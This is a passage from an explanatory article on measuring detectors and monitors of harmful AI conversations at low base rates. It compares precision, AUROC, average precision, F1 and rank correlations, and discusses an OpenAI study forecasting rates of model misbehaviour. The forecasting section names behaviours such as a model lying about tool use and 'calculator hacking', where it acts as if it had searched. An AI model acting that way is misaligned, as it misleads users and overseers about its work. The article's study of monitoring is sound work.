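In the million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, the service would catch 886 and raise about 13,000 false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.089%, a fifteenth of the measured rate. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 3,400 harmless cases with no false alarms, but the English test had about 700.

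The correction for enriched test sets can be just as large. In the category of social engineering (manipulating people into giving away money or access), precision on the test set was 95.7%. The rates and the sample size imply 111 hits among 120 harmful cases and 5 false alarms among 117 harmless ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision falls to 2.1%. This estimate depends almost entirely on the five false alarms, and the interval for the false-positive rate, 1.8% to 9.6%, gives a precision between 1% and 5%. In three other categories the service raised no false alarms, so its measured precision is 100% at every base rate. Tuzhykov therefore reports a conservative lower bound on precision for each category, which combines the lower limit for recall with the upper limit for the false-positive rate. For romance scams at a base rate of 1%, the bound is 20%.

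Whether the 6.4% is too low or too high depends on how well the test cases represent real traffic. The harmless ones were hard on purpose. In all languages together, the service flagged 10 of 171 messages that closely copied a harmful one with the harmful element removed, 8 of 624 legitimate messages on the same topics, and none of the other 358. Ordinary traffic is probably easier, which would mean fewer false alarms. The harmful cases may have been too easy, though. Two families of language models had written nearly all of them, and on 28 harmful cases from a third family recall was only 68%. The service also caught just 64% of reports by third parties about harm to somebody else. (The company that commissioned the study had itself been engaged by the vendor. According to Tuzhykov, the vendor saw the manuscript only to correct factual errors.)

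### What a hit rate depends on

Auditors of police searches, whose "hit rate" is precision, have studied a problem with it that also affects detectors.

Call the probability that a case is harmful, given everything the detector can observe about it, the risk of that case. If the detector flags every case with a risk of at least t, precision is the average risk of the flagged cases:

precision = ∫ₜ¹ r g(r) dr / ∫ₜ¹ g(r) dr,

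where g is the density of risk r over all cases. Precision therefore depends on the whole distribution of risk above the threshold. Suppose a monitor flags every conversation with a risk of 10% or more, in two languages. In both, risk above the threshold follows a power law cut off at 100%, with a density proportional to r^(−ζ−1). The integral is then

precision = [ζ / (ζ − 1)] × (t^(1−ζ) − 1) / (t^(−ζ) − 1).

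With a tail exponent of 2 in one language and 5 in the other, precision is about 18% in the first and 12.5% in the second. An auditor who saw only these two figures might conclude that the monitor was too quick to flag the second language, although the threshold is the same in both. If the threshold for the first language, which has the heavier tail, were lowered to 7%, its precision would be 13%, still above that of the second language, which would then have the stricter threshold.

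Economists call this infra-marginality. The threshold gives the score of the marginal case, which is only just flagged, while precision averages over all flagged cases.

The problem matters in policing because of the outcome test, proposed by the economist Gary Becker. Under this test, if searches of one group turn up contraband less often than searches of another, that is taken as evidence that officers search the first group on weaker suspicion. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a simple case where this inference fails. Each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone above 10%, whatever their race, find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. The outcome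 test would wrongly indicate bias against black drivers, even though the officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

Simoiu and colleagues then estimated the thresholds themselves, from 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina:

| Drivers | Share searched | Precision of searches | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
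| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Precision differs by only three points between white and black drivers, but the estimated threshold for white drivers is twice as high. Asian drivers show a larger gap in precision but only a small gap in thresholds. In Raleigh the two methods give opposite results. Searches of black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), yet the estimated threshold for black drivers was lower (6% against 9%). The estimated risk distribution for black drivers had a heavier tail, with four times as much of it above 20% as for white drivers.

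These thresholds are estimated with a model that has three unknowns for each group in each department, a threshold and two parameters for the distribution of risk. The data provide only two numbers, the share searched and the precision, so the estimates also depend on assumptions about the shape of that distribution and about how departments resemble each other. Simoiu and colleagues construct an example in which two opposite pairs of thresholds fit the same search rates and precisions, and they concede that in Raleigh it is hard to know for sure which test is right. They give several reasons to prefer theirs. One is that police there were three times as likely to search a stopped black driver because an officer had seen suspected contraband, which would explain a heavier tail.

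An older defence of the outcome test assumes that drivers respond to the risk of a search. If people who are likely to be searched carry contraband less often, risks above the threshold could fall to the threshold, and precision would then measure the threshold. Critics answered that this requires every driver to know their chance of being searched. The outcome test remains one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination, according to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024). *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), which concerns LinkedIn, also objects to comparing average outcomes in audits of algorithms, because the auditor often can't observe the distribution of true qualifications.

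To check whether a monitor applies the same standard to two groups, an auditor can have reviewers label cases from each group that scored just above the threshold, then compare the groups' precision on those cases.

Comparing two detectors on the same traffic is safer, provided both flag the same number of cases. Suppose reviewers read the k highest-scoring conversations each week. Precision among them is hits / k, and recall is hits divided by the number of harmful conversations. Both denominators are the same for every detector, so the two measures rank the detectors identically. The number of harmful conversations also limits precision among the top k. If 1,000 conversations are harmful and reviewers read 2,000, even a perfect detector reaches only 50%. The limit is higher for a smaller k, so a vendor's precision for the top 100 is weak evidence of the precision of a queue of 2,000.

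### The precision–recall curve and average precision

The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. For the monitor with three thresholds, precision falls from 33.4% at the strictest threshold to 0.9% at the loosest. The curve ends where the monitor flags everything, so recall is 100% and precision equals the base rate.

Average precision summarises the curve in one number. It is the mean, over all harmful cases, of the precision at a threshold that just includes that case:

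average precision = (1/n) × Σ (i / kᵢ),

where n is the number of harmful cases and kᵢ is the rank of the i-th harmful case from the top. If three harmful cases rank 1st, 3rd and 10th, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/10, and the average precision is 0.66. Researchers also call this measure AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, though other ways of computing the area can give different values.

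A detector with no information has an average precision equal to the base rate (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) uses the same baseline for a detector that gives every case the same score. An average precision of 0.05 is therefore no better than chance on a test set where one case in twenty is harmful, but it is 50 times the chance level on traffic where one in a thousand is.

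Like its chance level, a detector's average precision depends on the base rate. In the example with three harmful cases, replacing every harmless case with ten copies puts 10 harmless cases above the second harmful case and 70 above the third. The precisions become 1, 2/12 and 3/73, so their average falls from 0.66 to 0.40, while the AUROC stays the same. For the monitor with three thresholds, whose AUROC is about 0.96, the area under the precision–recall curve is about 0.97 on a balanced test set and 0.21 on the million conversations. Readers can compare average precision between two papers only if the test sets have the same base rate or each point of the curve has been corrected with the formula for enriched test sets.

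The area also depends on how software joins the points. Straight lines are correct on a ROC curve, since random flagging can reach any point on them, but wrong on a precision–recall curve. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, show how to interpolate the counts of hits and false alarms instead. If a detector has 5 hits and 5 false alarms at one threshold, and 10 hits and 30 false alarms at the next, each extra hit adds five false alarms. At 8 hits there are 20 false alarms, so precision is 28.6%, but a straight line would give 35%. For the monitor, drawing straight lines from a starting point of 100% precision at zero recall gives an area of 0.40, almost double the correct 0.21. The worst example Davis and Goadrich give is a detector known only from a single point, at 2% recall and perfect precision. Straight lines give an area of 0.50 for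 this detector, but the correct area is 0.031.

### F1 and the Matthews correlation

Two popular measures combine precision and recall at a single threshold. F1 is their harmonic mean, which in terms of the four counts is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2a / (2a + b + c).

The Matthews correlation is the Pearson correlation between the label (harmful or not) and the verdict (flagged or not):

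(ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for random flagging. When harmful cases and flags are both rare, it is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, √(precision × recall).

| Flag above | Recall | Precision | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 70 | 80% | 7.4% | 0.14 | 0.24 |
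| 90 | 50% | 33.4% | 0.40 | 0.41 |

F1 and the Matthews correlation both depend on the base rate. On a balanced test set, the threshold of 70 would have an F1 of 0.88 and a Matthews correlation of 0.80, with the same recall and false-positive rate as in the table.

F1 ignores correct negatives and treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Few operators would choose to give a missed threat and a wasted review equal weight, but those who use F1 accept that weighting, even if they haven't considered it. The more general Fβ counts a miss as β² times as bad as a false alarm, so F2 counts a miss as four times as bad.

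Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 also sets a higher threshold for a better detector. Flagging one more case with risk r adds 2r to the expected numerator of F1 and 1 to its denominator, which raises F1 only if r is more than half the current F1. The best threshold for F1 is therefore a risk of 20% for a detector that can reach an F1 of 0.40, and 45% for one that can reach 0.90. The worse detector would flag a case with a 30% risk of harm, but the better one would not. Neither threshold depends on how many flags the reviewers can handle.

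Swapping "harmful" and "harmless" changes F1 but not the Matthews correlation. With harmless as the positive class, the monitor's F1 at a threshold of 70 is 0.995 instead of 0.14. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the Matthews correlation as generally more robust to imbalance than many other measures, but warns that it can become unstable when the imbalance is extreme, because it depends on a threshold. F1 has the same weakness. In the table, changing only the threshold moves the Matthews correlation between 0.09 and 0.41, and F1 between 0.02 and 0.40.

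Papers that compare anomaly detectors by F1 therefore need a common rule for the threshold. *VAE-Inf* (2026) sets it so that the share of cases flagged equals the share of rare cases in the test set. For example, if 0.17% of credit card transactions in a collection are fraudulent, it flags the top 0.17%. The number of flags then equals the number of rare cases, so there are as many misses as false alarms, and precision, recall and F1 are all equal. This "F1" is precision among the top k, where k is the number of rare cases according to the test labels, which nobody knows exactly in deployment.

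### Average precision or AUROC?

Some evidence supports the common view among researchers that average precision is a better measure than AUROC when one class is rare, but much of the work people cite for it is about a different claim.

Saito and Rehmsmeier made the best-known case for precision and recall. They simulated two detectors on a scale from 0 to 1. In the one with good early retrieval, harmful scores spread evenly over the scale and harmless scores crowd towards the bottom, which gives

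recall = (false-positive rate)^(1/4).

In the one with poor early retrieval, harmless scores spread evenly and harmful scores crowd towards the top:

recall = 1 − (1 − false-positive rate)⁴.

Both have an AUROC of 0.80. Working out the other measures from these formulas shows how much that figure hides:

| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 18% | 0.4% |
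| Average precision, 1 case in 11 harmful | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Average precision, 1 case in 1,000 harmful | 0.12 | 0.003 |

Saito and Rehmsmeier also argued that readers misjudge ROC plots. In their example of poor early retrieval, one point on the ROC curve represents 500 hits with 160 false alarms in the balanced sample and 1,600 in the imbalanced one. The ROC plot looks the same for both samples, but the precision–recall plot shows precision of about 76% in the first and about 24% in the second.

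They then retested programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which code for small regulatory molecules. One test set had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886 compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder, but MiRFinder had the largest area under the precision–recall curve, 0.106 compared with 0.054 for RNAmicro. At a recall of 25%, about a quarter of MiRFinder's picks were real, while the precision of the other programs was close to chance. A biologist who has to check candidates in a laboratory would therefore want MiRFinder, despite its lower AUROC.

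McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. Their first theorem writes both measures as averages over the scores t of harmful cases:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)],

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × E[FPR(t) / flagged(t)],

where FPR(t) is the false-positive rate at threshold t and flagged(t) is the share of all cases scoring above t. The second line follows because precision equals 1 − (1 − p) × FPR / flagged. Apart from the base rate, which is the same for every detector on a given test set, the only difference is the division by flagged(t). A false-positive rate gets a weight of 1,000 at a threshold that flags 0.1% of cases, and a weight of 10 at one that flags 10%.

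The second theorem concerns mistakes in which a harmful case is ranked directly below a harmless one. Swapping the two always raises the AUROC by the same amount, but according to the theorem, the swap raises average precision more when the two cases have higher scores. In a list of 100 cases with harmful ones at ranks 1, 3 and 10, moving the one at rank 3 up a place adds 0.111 to average precision, and moving the one at rank 10 up a place adds 0.011. Each move adds 0.003 to the AUROC.

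The second theorem is slightly too strong as stated. Moving a harmful case up one place from rank k, past a harmless one, raises average precision by the precision at rank k divided by k − 1 and by the number of harmful cases. This gain is usually smaller further down the list, but it can be larger if precision rises quickly enough. For example, suppose a list has four harmless cases, then three harmful ones, one harmless and one harmful. Swapping the cases at ranks 4 and 5 raises the precision at the harmful case from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050, while swapping those at ranks 8 and 9 raises it from 4/9 to 4/8, a gain of 0.056. Exceptions occur only when a detector does badly at the very top of its ranking, as with the membership attacks whose highest-ranked pictures were mostly non-members.

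McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the event is. They recommend average precision where false positives waste limited resources, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising molecules. They recommend AUROC where nobody knows how people will use the detector, and where misses are very harmful, as in cancer screening. The threshold in screening will be low, so mistakes among the highest scores won't change which patients it misses. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) takes a similar view. It finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and warns against confusing class imbalance with the consequences of errors.

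The advice about costly misses assumes that the operator can lower the threshold until few harmful cases escape. An operator who can review only 2,000 of a million conversations a week can't do that, however terrible a miss would be. The threshold has to stay near the top 0.2% of scores, so the way the detector ranks the other 99.8% doesn't affect what reviewers find. Rarity therefore matters in practice because of the alarm budget, though McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone isn't a reason to prefer the precision–recall curve.

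They also object that average precision can be unfair to groups in which the event is rarer. Their third theorem considers two groups with different base rates and a detector that is well calibrated in the rarer one, meaning that its scores there equal the true risks. As the rarer group's base rate approaches zero, the correction that would most improve average precision almost certainly lies within the other group. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting random changes to the ranking by average precision lowered the AUROC within the 1% group, whereas selecting them by overall AUROC raised it in both groups. On four real datasets the effect was mild. It grew with the gap between the groups' base rates and was mixed where the rates were similar. Tuning a monitor for average precision across several kinds of harm could likewise improve it mainly on the most common kind.

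McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly with language models, for the origin of the general claim that the area under the precision–recall curve is a better measure than the AUROC when classes are very unequal. They found 424 papers that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. The most frequently cited source, in 144 papers, is Davis and Goadrich, who recommend looking at precision–recall curves when classes are very unequal but never say that the area under the curve is a better measure than the AUROC. Saito and Rehmsmeier also end by recommending the plot. *VAE-Inf* still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the claim, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the warning that AUROC can mislead when classes are very unequal.

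Davis and Goadrich proved that one detector's ROC curve dominates another's, meaning that it is nowhere below it, exactly when its precision–recall curve dominates too. At any given recall, both detectors have the same number of hits, so the one with the lower false-positive rate has fewer false alarms and therefore higher precision. The argument also works in reverse and holds at every base rate. So if one ROC curve dominates, AUROC and a correctly computed area under the precision–recall curve can't rank the two detectors in opposite orders.

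AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve can rank two detectors differently only when their ROC curves cross. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases. One detector ranks just over half of the positives at the very top and has an AUROC of 0.813 and a precision–recall area of 0.514. The other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but a precision–recall area of only 0.038. An evaluator can therefore plot both ROC curves first, on logarithmic axes. If they don't cross, the only remaining doubt about which detector ranks higher comes from sampling error.

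If they do cross, average precision is usually closer than AUROC to what an operator with a small alarm budget needs, but it is not designed for that budget. Suppose reviewers read the top 2,000 conversations, and 500 of the top 2,001 are harmful, including the one at rank 2,001. Swapping that one with a harmless conversation at rank 2,000 puts it in front of a reviewer. Swapping a harmful conversation at rank 2 with a harmless one at rank 1 doesn't change which conversations reviewers read, yet it can add 4,000 times as much to average precision. AUROC rises by the same amount for either swap, and for a similar swap at rank 500,000.

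*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas because neither controls the share of flags that are false. It proposes setting a maximum for that share and measuring the highest recall a detector can reach within it. If an operator requires at least a third of flags to be correct, only 90 of the monitor's three thresholds qualifies, and recall there is 50%. If one correct flag in twenty is enough, the operator could use the threshold of 70, where recall is 80%. This measure is much like recall at a fixed false-positive rate, but it limits the share of false flags, which reviewers experience directly. Its result also changes with the base rate, so on an enriched test set the evaluator has to correct precision before applying the limit.

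## Rank correlation and AUROC

Some evaluators report a correlation between scores and outcomes instead of an area under a curve. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers test whether a language model's uncertainty predicts its wrong answers. These researchers measure a rank correlation between uncertainty and error, most often the AUROC. Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations contain the same information as the AUROC when the outcome is yes or no, but their size also depends on the base rate.

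### Deriving the two formulas

Kendall's tau compares pairs of cases. It is the chance that two random cases have the same order by score as by outcome, minus the chance that they have opposite orders. If the outcome is harmful or harmless, two random cases differ in outcome with probability 2p(1 − p). When they do, and no scores tie, the harmful one has the higher score with probability AUROC and the lower score with probability 1 − AUROC. So

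tau = 2p(1 − p) × (2·AUROC − 1).

Dey and Zipunnikov (2019), in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula*, give an equivalent formula. Statistical software usually reports a version called tau-b, which corrects for ties by dividing tau by

√[(1 − chance that two scores tie) × (1 − chance that two outcomes tie)].

Without ties in the scores the first factor is 1, and the second is 2p(1 − p), which leaves

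tau-b = √(2p(1 − p)) × (2·AUROC − 1).

Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation between ranks. Let each case's rank be the share of all cases that score below it, so that ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a variance of 1/12. A harmful case outranks half of the harmful cases on average, and a share AUROC of the harmless ones. Its average rank is therefore p/2 + (1 − p) × AUROC. For a harmless case the average is (1 − p)/2 + p × (1 − AUROC), and the difference between the two simplifies to AUROC − ½. The correlation of any quantity with a yes-or-no label is the difference between its two class means, times √(p(1 − p)), divided by its standard deviation. Here the standard deviation is 1/√12, so

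Spearman = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2·AUROC − 1).

| Base rate | Spearman, perfect detector | Tau-b, perfect detector | Spearman, AUROC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| 0.01% | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

A Spearman correlation of 0.05 on the million conversations is close to the maximum, although most readers would think it means the monitor barely works. Comparing Spearman correlations across different base rates is also misleading. A detector with an AUROC of 0.60 on a balanced test set has a Spearman correlation of 0.17, and so does a perfect detector on a test set where 1% of cases are harmful.

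A reader who knows the base rate can undo the scaling:

AUROC = ½ + Spearman / (2√(3p(1 − p))).

A published correlation of 0.04 at a base rate of 0.1% thus corresponds to an AUROC of 0.87.

Both correlations stay below 1 even for a perfect detector because they are symmetric, meaning that swapping score and outcome doesn't change them. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025) point out in *Assessing Monotone Dependence* that a perfect detector's score determines the label, but the label can't determine the score, since 999,000 conversations with different scores share the same label. No symmetric measure can equal 1 in every case where the score determines the outcome. Asymmetric versions, which correct only for ties in the outcome, reach 1, and for a yes-or-no outcome they equal 2·AUROC − 1 at every base rate.

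### Ties in the score

Both formulas assume that no two scores are equal. If scores tie, the Spearman formula has to be divided by √(1 − t), where t is the chance that three random cases all share one score. For a perfect detector that gives every harmful case a 1 and every harmless case a 0, this correction raises the Spearman correlation from 0.055 to 1.

The monitor with three thresholds shows the same effect. Its scores are untied and have an AUROC of about 0.96, but their Spearman correlation is 0.05. If the operator keeps only the flags at the threshold of 90, where recall is 50%, the AUROC falls to 0.75 and the Spearman correlation rises to 0.41. This equals the monitor's Matthews correlation at that threshold, because the tie-corrected formula that *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) works out is the same as the Matthews correlation for two yes-or-no variables.

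Some software leaves out the tie correction. According to *Modeling Count Data via Copulas* (2020), uncorrected Spearman can't exceed 0.75 for two yes-or-no variables, and uncorrected tau can't exceed 0.5. Those limits apply when half the cases are harmful. At a base rate of 0.1%, they fall to 0.003 and 0.002. A reported correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the base rate, how the software handles ties and how many scores are tied. Calculating the AUROC from the scores is simpler.

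### Label errors at low base rates

In a comparison of measures across six models, *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found the AUROC mostly flat as the base rate changed. But this stability requires correct labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a random share e of the labels is flipped, the measured value becomes

AUROC × (1 − 2e) + e.

With 0.2% of labels flipped, an AUROC of 0.96 would hardly move. However, the formula is only right for classes of equal size. Take the earlier grader that put 1,998 harmless conversations in the same class as the 1,000 harmful ones. If the mislabelled conversations score like other harmless ones, they win half their comparisons, and the measured AUROC is

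(1,000 × 0.96 + 1,998 × 0.50) / 2,998 = 0.65.

### Where the weight falls

The AUROC weights all false-positive rates equally, so with an alarm budget of 0.1%, 99.9% of its weight falls on thresholds that produce more alarms than the reviewers can handle. Both rank correlations have the same weighting, because they are rescaled versions of the AUROC when no scores are tied.

For example, if a change to a monitor moves 100 missed harmful conversations from the middle of the ranking to just below the threshold, each passes about 498,500 harmless conversations. This raises the AUROC by 0.05 and Spearman's correlation by 0.005, but reviewers find nothing new. If another change moves 100 missed harmful conversations from just below the threshold to the very top, recall rises by ten percentage points. But the AUROC rises by only 0.0001 and Spearman's correlation by 0.00001, because each conversation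 passes only the 999 harmless ones above the threshold.

Detectors A, B and C all have an AUROC of 0.90, a Spearman correlation of 0.044 and a tau-b of 0.036, but their recalls at that budget are 80%, 10% and 0.5%.

### When harm comes in degrees

Many harms vary in severity, such as the amount of money lost or the number of people hurt. An evaluator can choose a cut-off and treat everything above it as harmful, but the choice affects the AUROC. Dey and Zipunnikov model the yes-or-no outcome as whether a hidden continuous quantity exceeds a cut-off. In their model, a score that has a correlation of 0.4 with the hidden quantity has an AUROC of about 0.68 if half the cases count as harmful and about 0.8 if only the worst 1% do. A detector can therefore appear to improve just because the evaluator raised the cut-off.

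The choice of correctness measure can also favour a particular method. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked at several ways to decide whether an answer is correct, including overlap with a reference answer and judgement by another language model. When they picked the measure and settings that best suited each uncertainty method, one method's share of top-three finishes rose from 12.5% to 50%.

Spearman's correlation avoids the cut-off by using the whole order of severities. For a continuous severity, Walz and colleagues prove that it amounts to an average of AUROCs over every possible cut-off:

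(Spearman + 1) / 2 = 6 ∫₀¹ α(1 − α) AUROC(α) dα,

where AUROC(α) counts a case as harmful if its severity exceeds that of a share α of all cases. The weight α(1 − α) is greatest at the median and vanishes at both ends. Cut-offs within the worst 10% of cases get 2.8% of the total weight, and those within the worst 0.1% get three millionths.

Real traffic is different because nearly every conversation has a severity of zero. Spearman's correlation then mostly measures whether harmful cases outscore harmless ones. With a base rate of 0.1% and harmful cases that all differ in severity, another formula by Walz and colleagues implies that comparisons between two harmful cases get about one part in three million of the weight. In the version based on Kendall's tau, they get one part in 2,000. A monitor could rank every catastrophe below every minor offence, and neither measure would noticeably change.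 To check whether a monitor gives the worst cases the highest scores, an evaluator has to calculate the correlation among harmful cases alone, or report recall separately for each level of severity.

### Pearson correlation under heavy tails

Pearson correlation takes account of how bad the worst cases are, but sometimes those cases determine almost all of its value. It multiplies each case's distance from the average score by its distance from the average severity, adds up the products, and divides by a measure of the total spread. Suppose 999 cases have unrelated scores and severities, each with a standard deviation of 1. Adding one case that is 50 standard deviations above the mean on both raises the Pearson correlation from about 0 to 0.71, but changes Spearman's correlation by only 0.003.

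More data won't fix this if the tails are heavy enough. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) note in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* that Pearson correlation is defined only for variables with finite variance. A power law has infinite variance if its exponent is below 2. Software will still calculate a correlation between −1 and 1 from any sample, so the user gets no warning of the problem, as van der Hofstad and Litvak (2012) observe in *Degree-degree dependencies in random graphs with heavy-tailed degrees*.

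Van der Hofstad and Litvak analyse variables that are sums of shared heavy-tailed parts. In a simple case, the score is a shared part plus noise, and the severity is the same shared part plus something the monitor can't detect. All three components are independent and follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5. In a large sample, the largest single value can outweigh most of the rest. If it belongs to the shared part, score and severity are both huge in that case, and the sample correlation is close to 1. If it belongs to either of the other parts, only the score or only the severity is huge, and the correlation is low. They prove that the sample correlation does not converge to a fixed number as the sample grows. Two independent samples from the same process can therefore give very different values, even when both are large, while their Spearman correlations will be close.

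With an exponent between 2 and 4, a true Pearson correlation exists, but estimates approach it slowly.

### Logarithms and tail dependence

Taking logarithms of both variables before calculating the Pearson correlation makes power-law tails light, as it did for detector C's scores. It also makes errors proportional, so predicting 20 for a loss of 10 is as bad as predicting 2,000 for a loss of 1,000.

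Here are eight incidents, with the loss in thousands of dollars and the losses that three invented monitors predicted:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 4,096 |
| Monitor X | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4,096 |
| Monitor Y | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 12 |
| Monitor Z | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 128 |

Each measure prefers a different monitor:

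| | Pearson | Spearman | Pearson of logarithms | Position of worst incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor X | 1.00 | −0.33 | 0.43 | 1st |
| Monitor Y | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 4th |
| Monitor Z | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1st |

X predicts the largest loss exactly but ranks the other seven in reverse order. Without the largest loss, its Pearson correlation would fall from 1.00 to −0.59. Y is right about every incident except the one that matters most, and this error barely lowers its Spearman correlation. Z predicts only one loss exactly, a loss of 32, but it separates large losses from small ones fairly well.

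Which monitor is best depends on how the harm from the incidents adds up. The largest incident accounts for 97% of the total loss, so an insurer who pays for all eight should prefer X, and Pearson correlation correctly favours X in that case. But that result depends on a single incident, which is little evidence that X would detect the next large loss.

An operator with a small alarm budget may care only whether the worst cases get the highest scores. Tail dependence measures this as the share of the most severe cases that are also among the highest-scoring cases, where both groups make up the same fraction of all cases, in the limit as that fraction shrinks to zero. In practice an evaluator has to stop at some fraction, such as 0.1%, and the measure is then recall for the worst 0.1% of cases when the monitor flags the top 0.1% of scores.

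A high correlation doesn't guarantee that this share is high. If score and severity are jointly normal with a Pearson correlation of 0.9, their Spearman correlation is 0.89. Of the worst tenth of cases, 69% are in the top tenth by score, but of the worst thousandth only 44% are in the top thousandth, and the share keeps falling towards zero at stricter cut-offs. In the example with shared power-law parts, the share tends to one half, since an extreme severity comes from the shared part about half the time. But tail dependence ignores how severe a case is once it passes the cut-off, and estimates of it depend on the few cases beyond that point.

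### Forecasting how often a model misbehaves

OpenAI has used a correlation on a logarithmic scale to judge forecasts of how often a new model will show rare misbehaviour. The study doesn't test whether a detector can find individual cases, but it raises the same problem of values that differ by orders of magnitude.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. Automated graders then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of simulated replies containing misbehaviour as their forecast and compared it with the rate the same graders measured after release. If the graders make the same error in both places, the two rates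 can match even though both are wrong.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates, across 60 pairs of a category and a model release. The median error was a factor of 1.5. Among categories of disallowed content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Over all categories with changes that large, including misaligned behaviour such as deception, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

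The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. For GPT-5.4, the actual rates ran from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and any forecast that knows which misbehaviours are common will have a high correlation over so wide a range. Simply assuming that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model does nearly as well. The published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories give these figures:

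| | Simulation | Same as last time |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Spearman | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Pearson of logarithms | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median error | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Largest error | 21-fold | 5-fold |

The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Without that category, the simulation's correlation on the logarithmic scale would be 0.95, against 0.88 for the simple assumption. Taking logarithms therefore reduces the influence of an extreme case but doesn't remove it. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might fix.

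None of the three correlations measures constant bias. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were about a third too low on geometric average, and dividing them all by ten would not change the correlations.

The simulation improved on the simple assumption mainly in categories where the rate changed a lot. Its error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. That is a reasonable tradeoff for someone worried about surprises, although nobody knows before release which categories will change.

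Williams and colleagues had also registered a formal test of whether the simulation beats the simple assumption overall, and the result did not support this (p = 0.66). They fixed the forecasts for this test after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes, and later corrected an error in one of the earlier rates. The test averages a score based on the probability each forecast gave the observed counts, so common misbehaviours dominate it. Fabricated facts alone counted against the simulation about 70 times as much as extremism counted in its favour, even though the rate of extremism had risen more than fivefold.

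OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of one million.

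## Scoring yes-or-no warnings and probabilities as events grow rarer

AUROC and average precision need a score for every case, but some detectors output only yes-or-no warnings. A weather service either issues a tornado warning or doesn't, and a vendor's monitor may return only "block" or "allow". The evaluator has four counts and one operating point, with no threshold to adjust to an alarm budget. Meteorologists have been devising scores for this situation since Finley's tornado forecasts.

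### Four scores for Finley

Many skill scores have the form

(actual score − score expected by chance) / (perfect score − score expected by chance).

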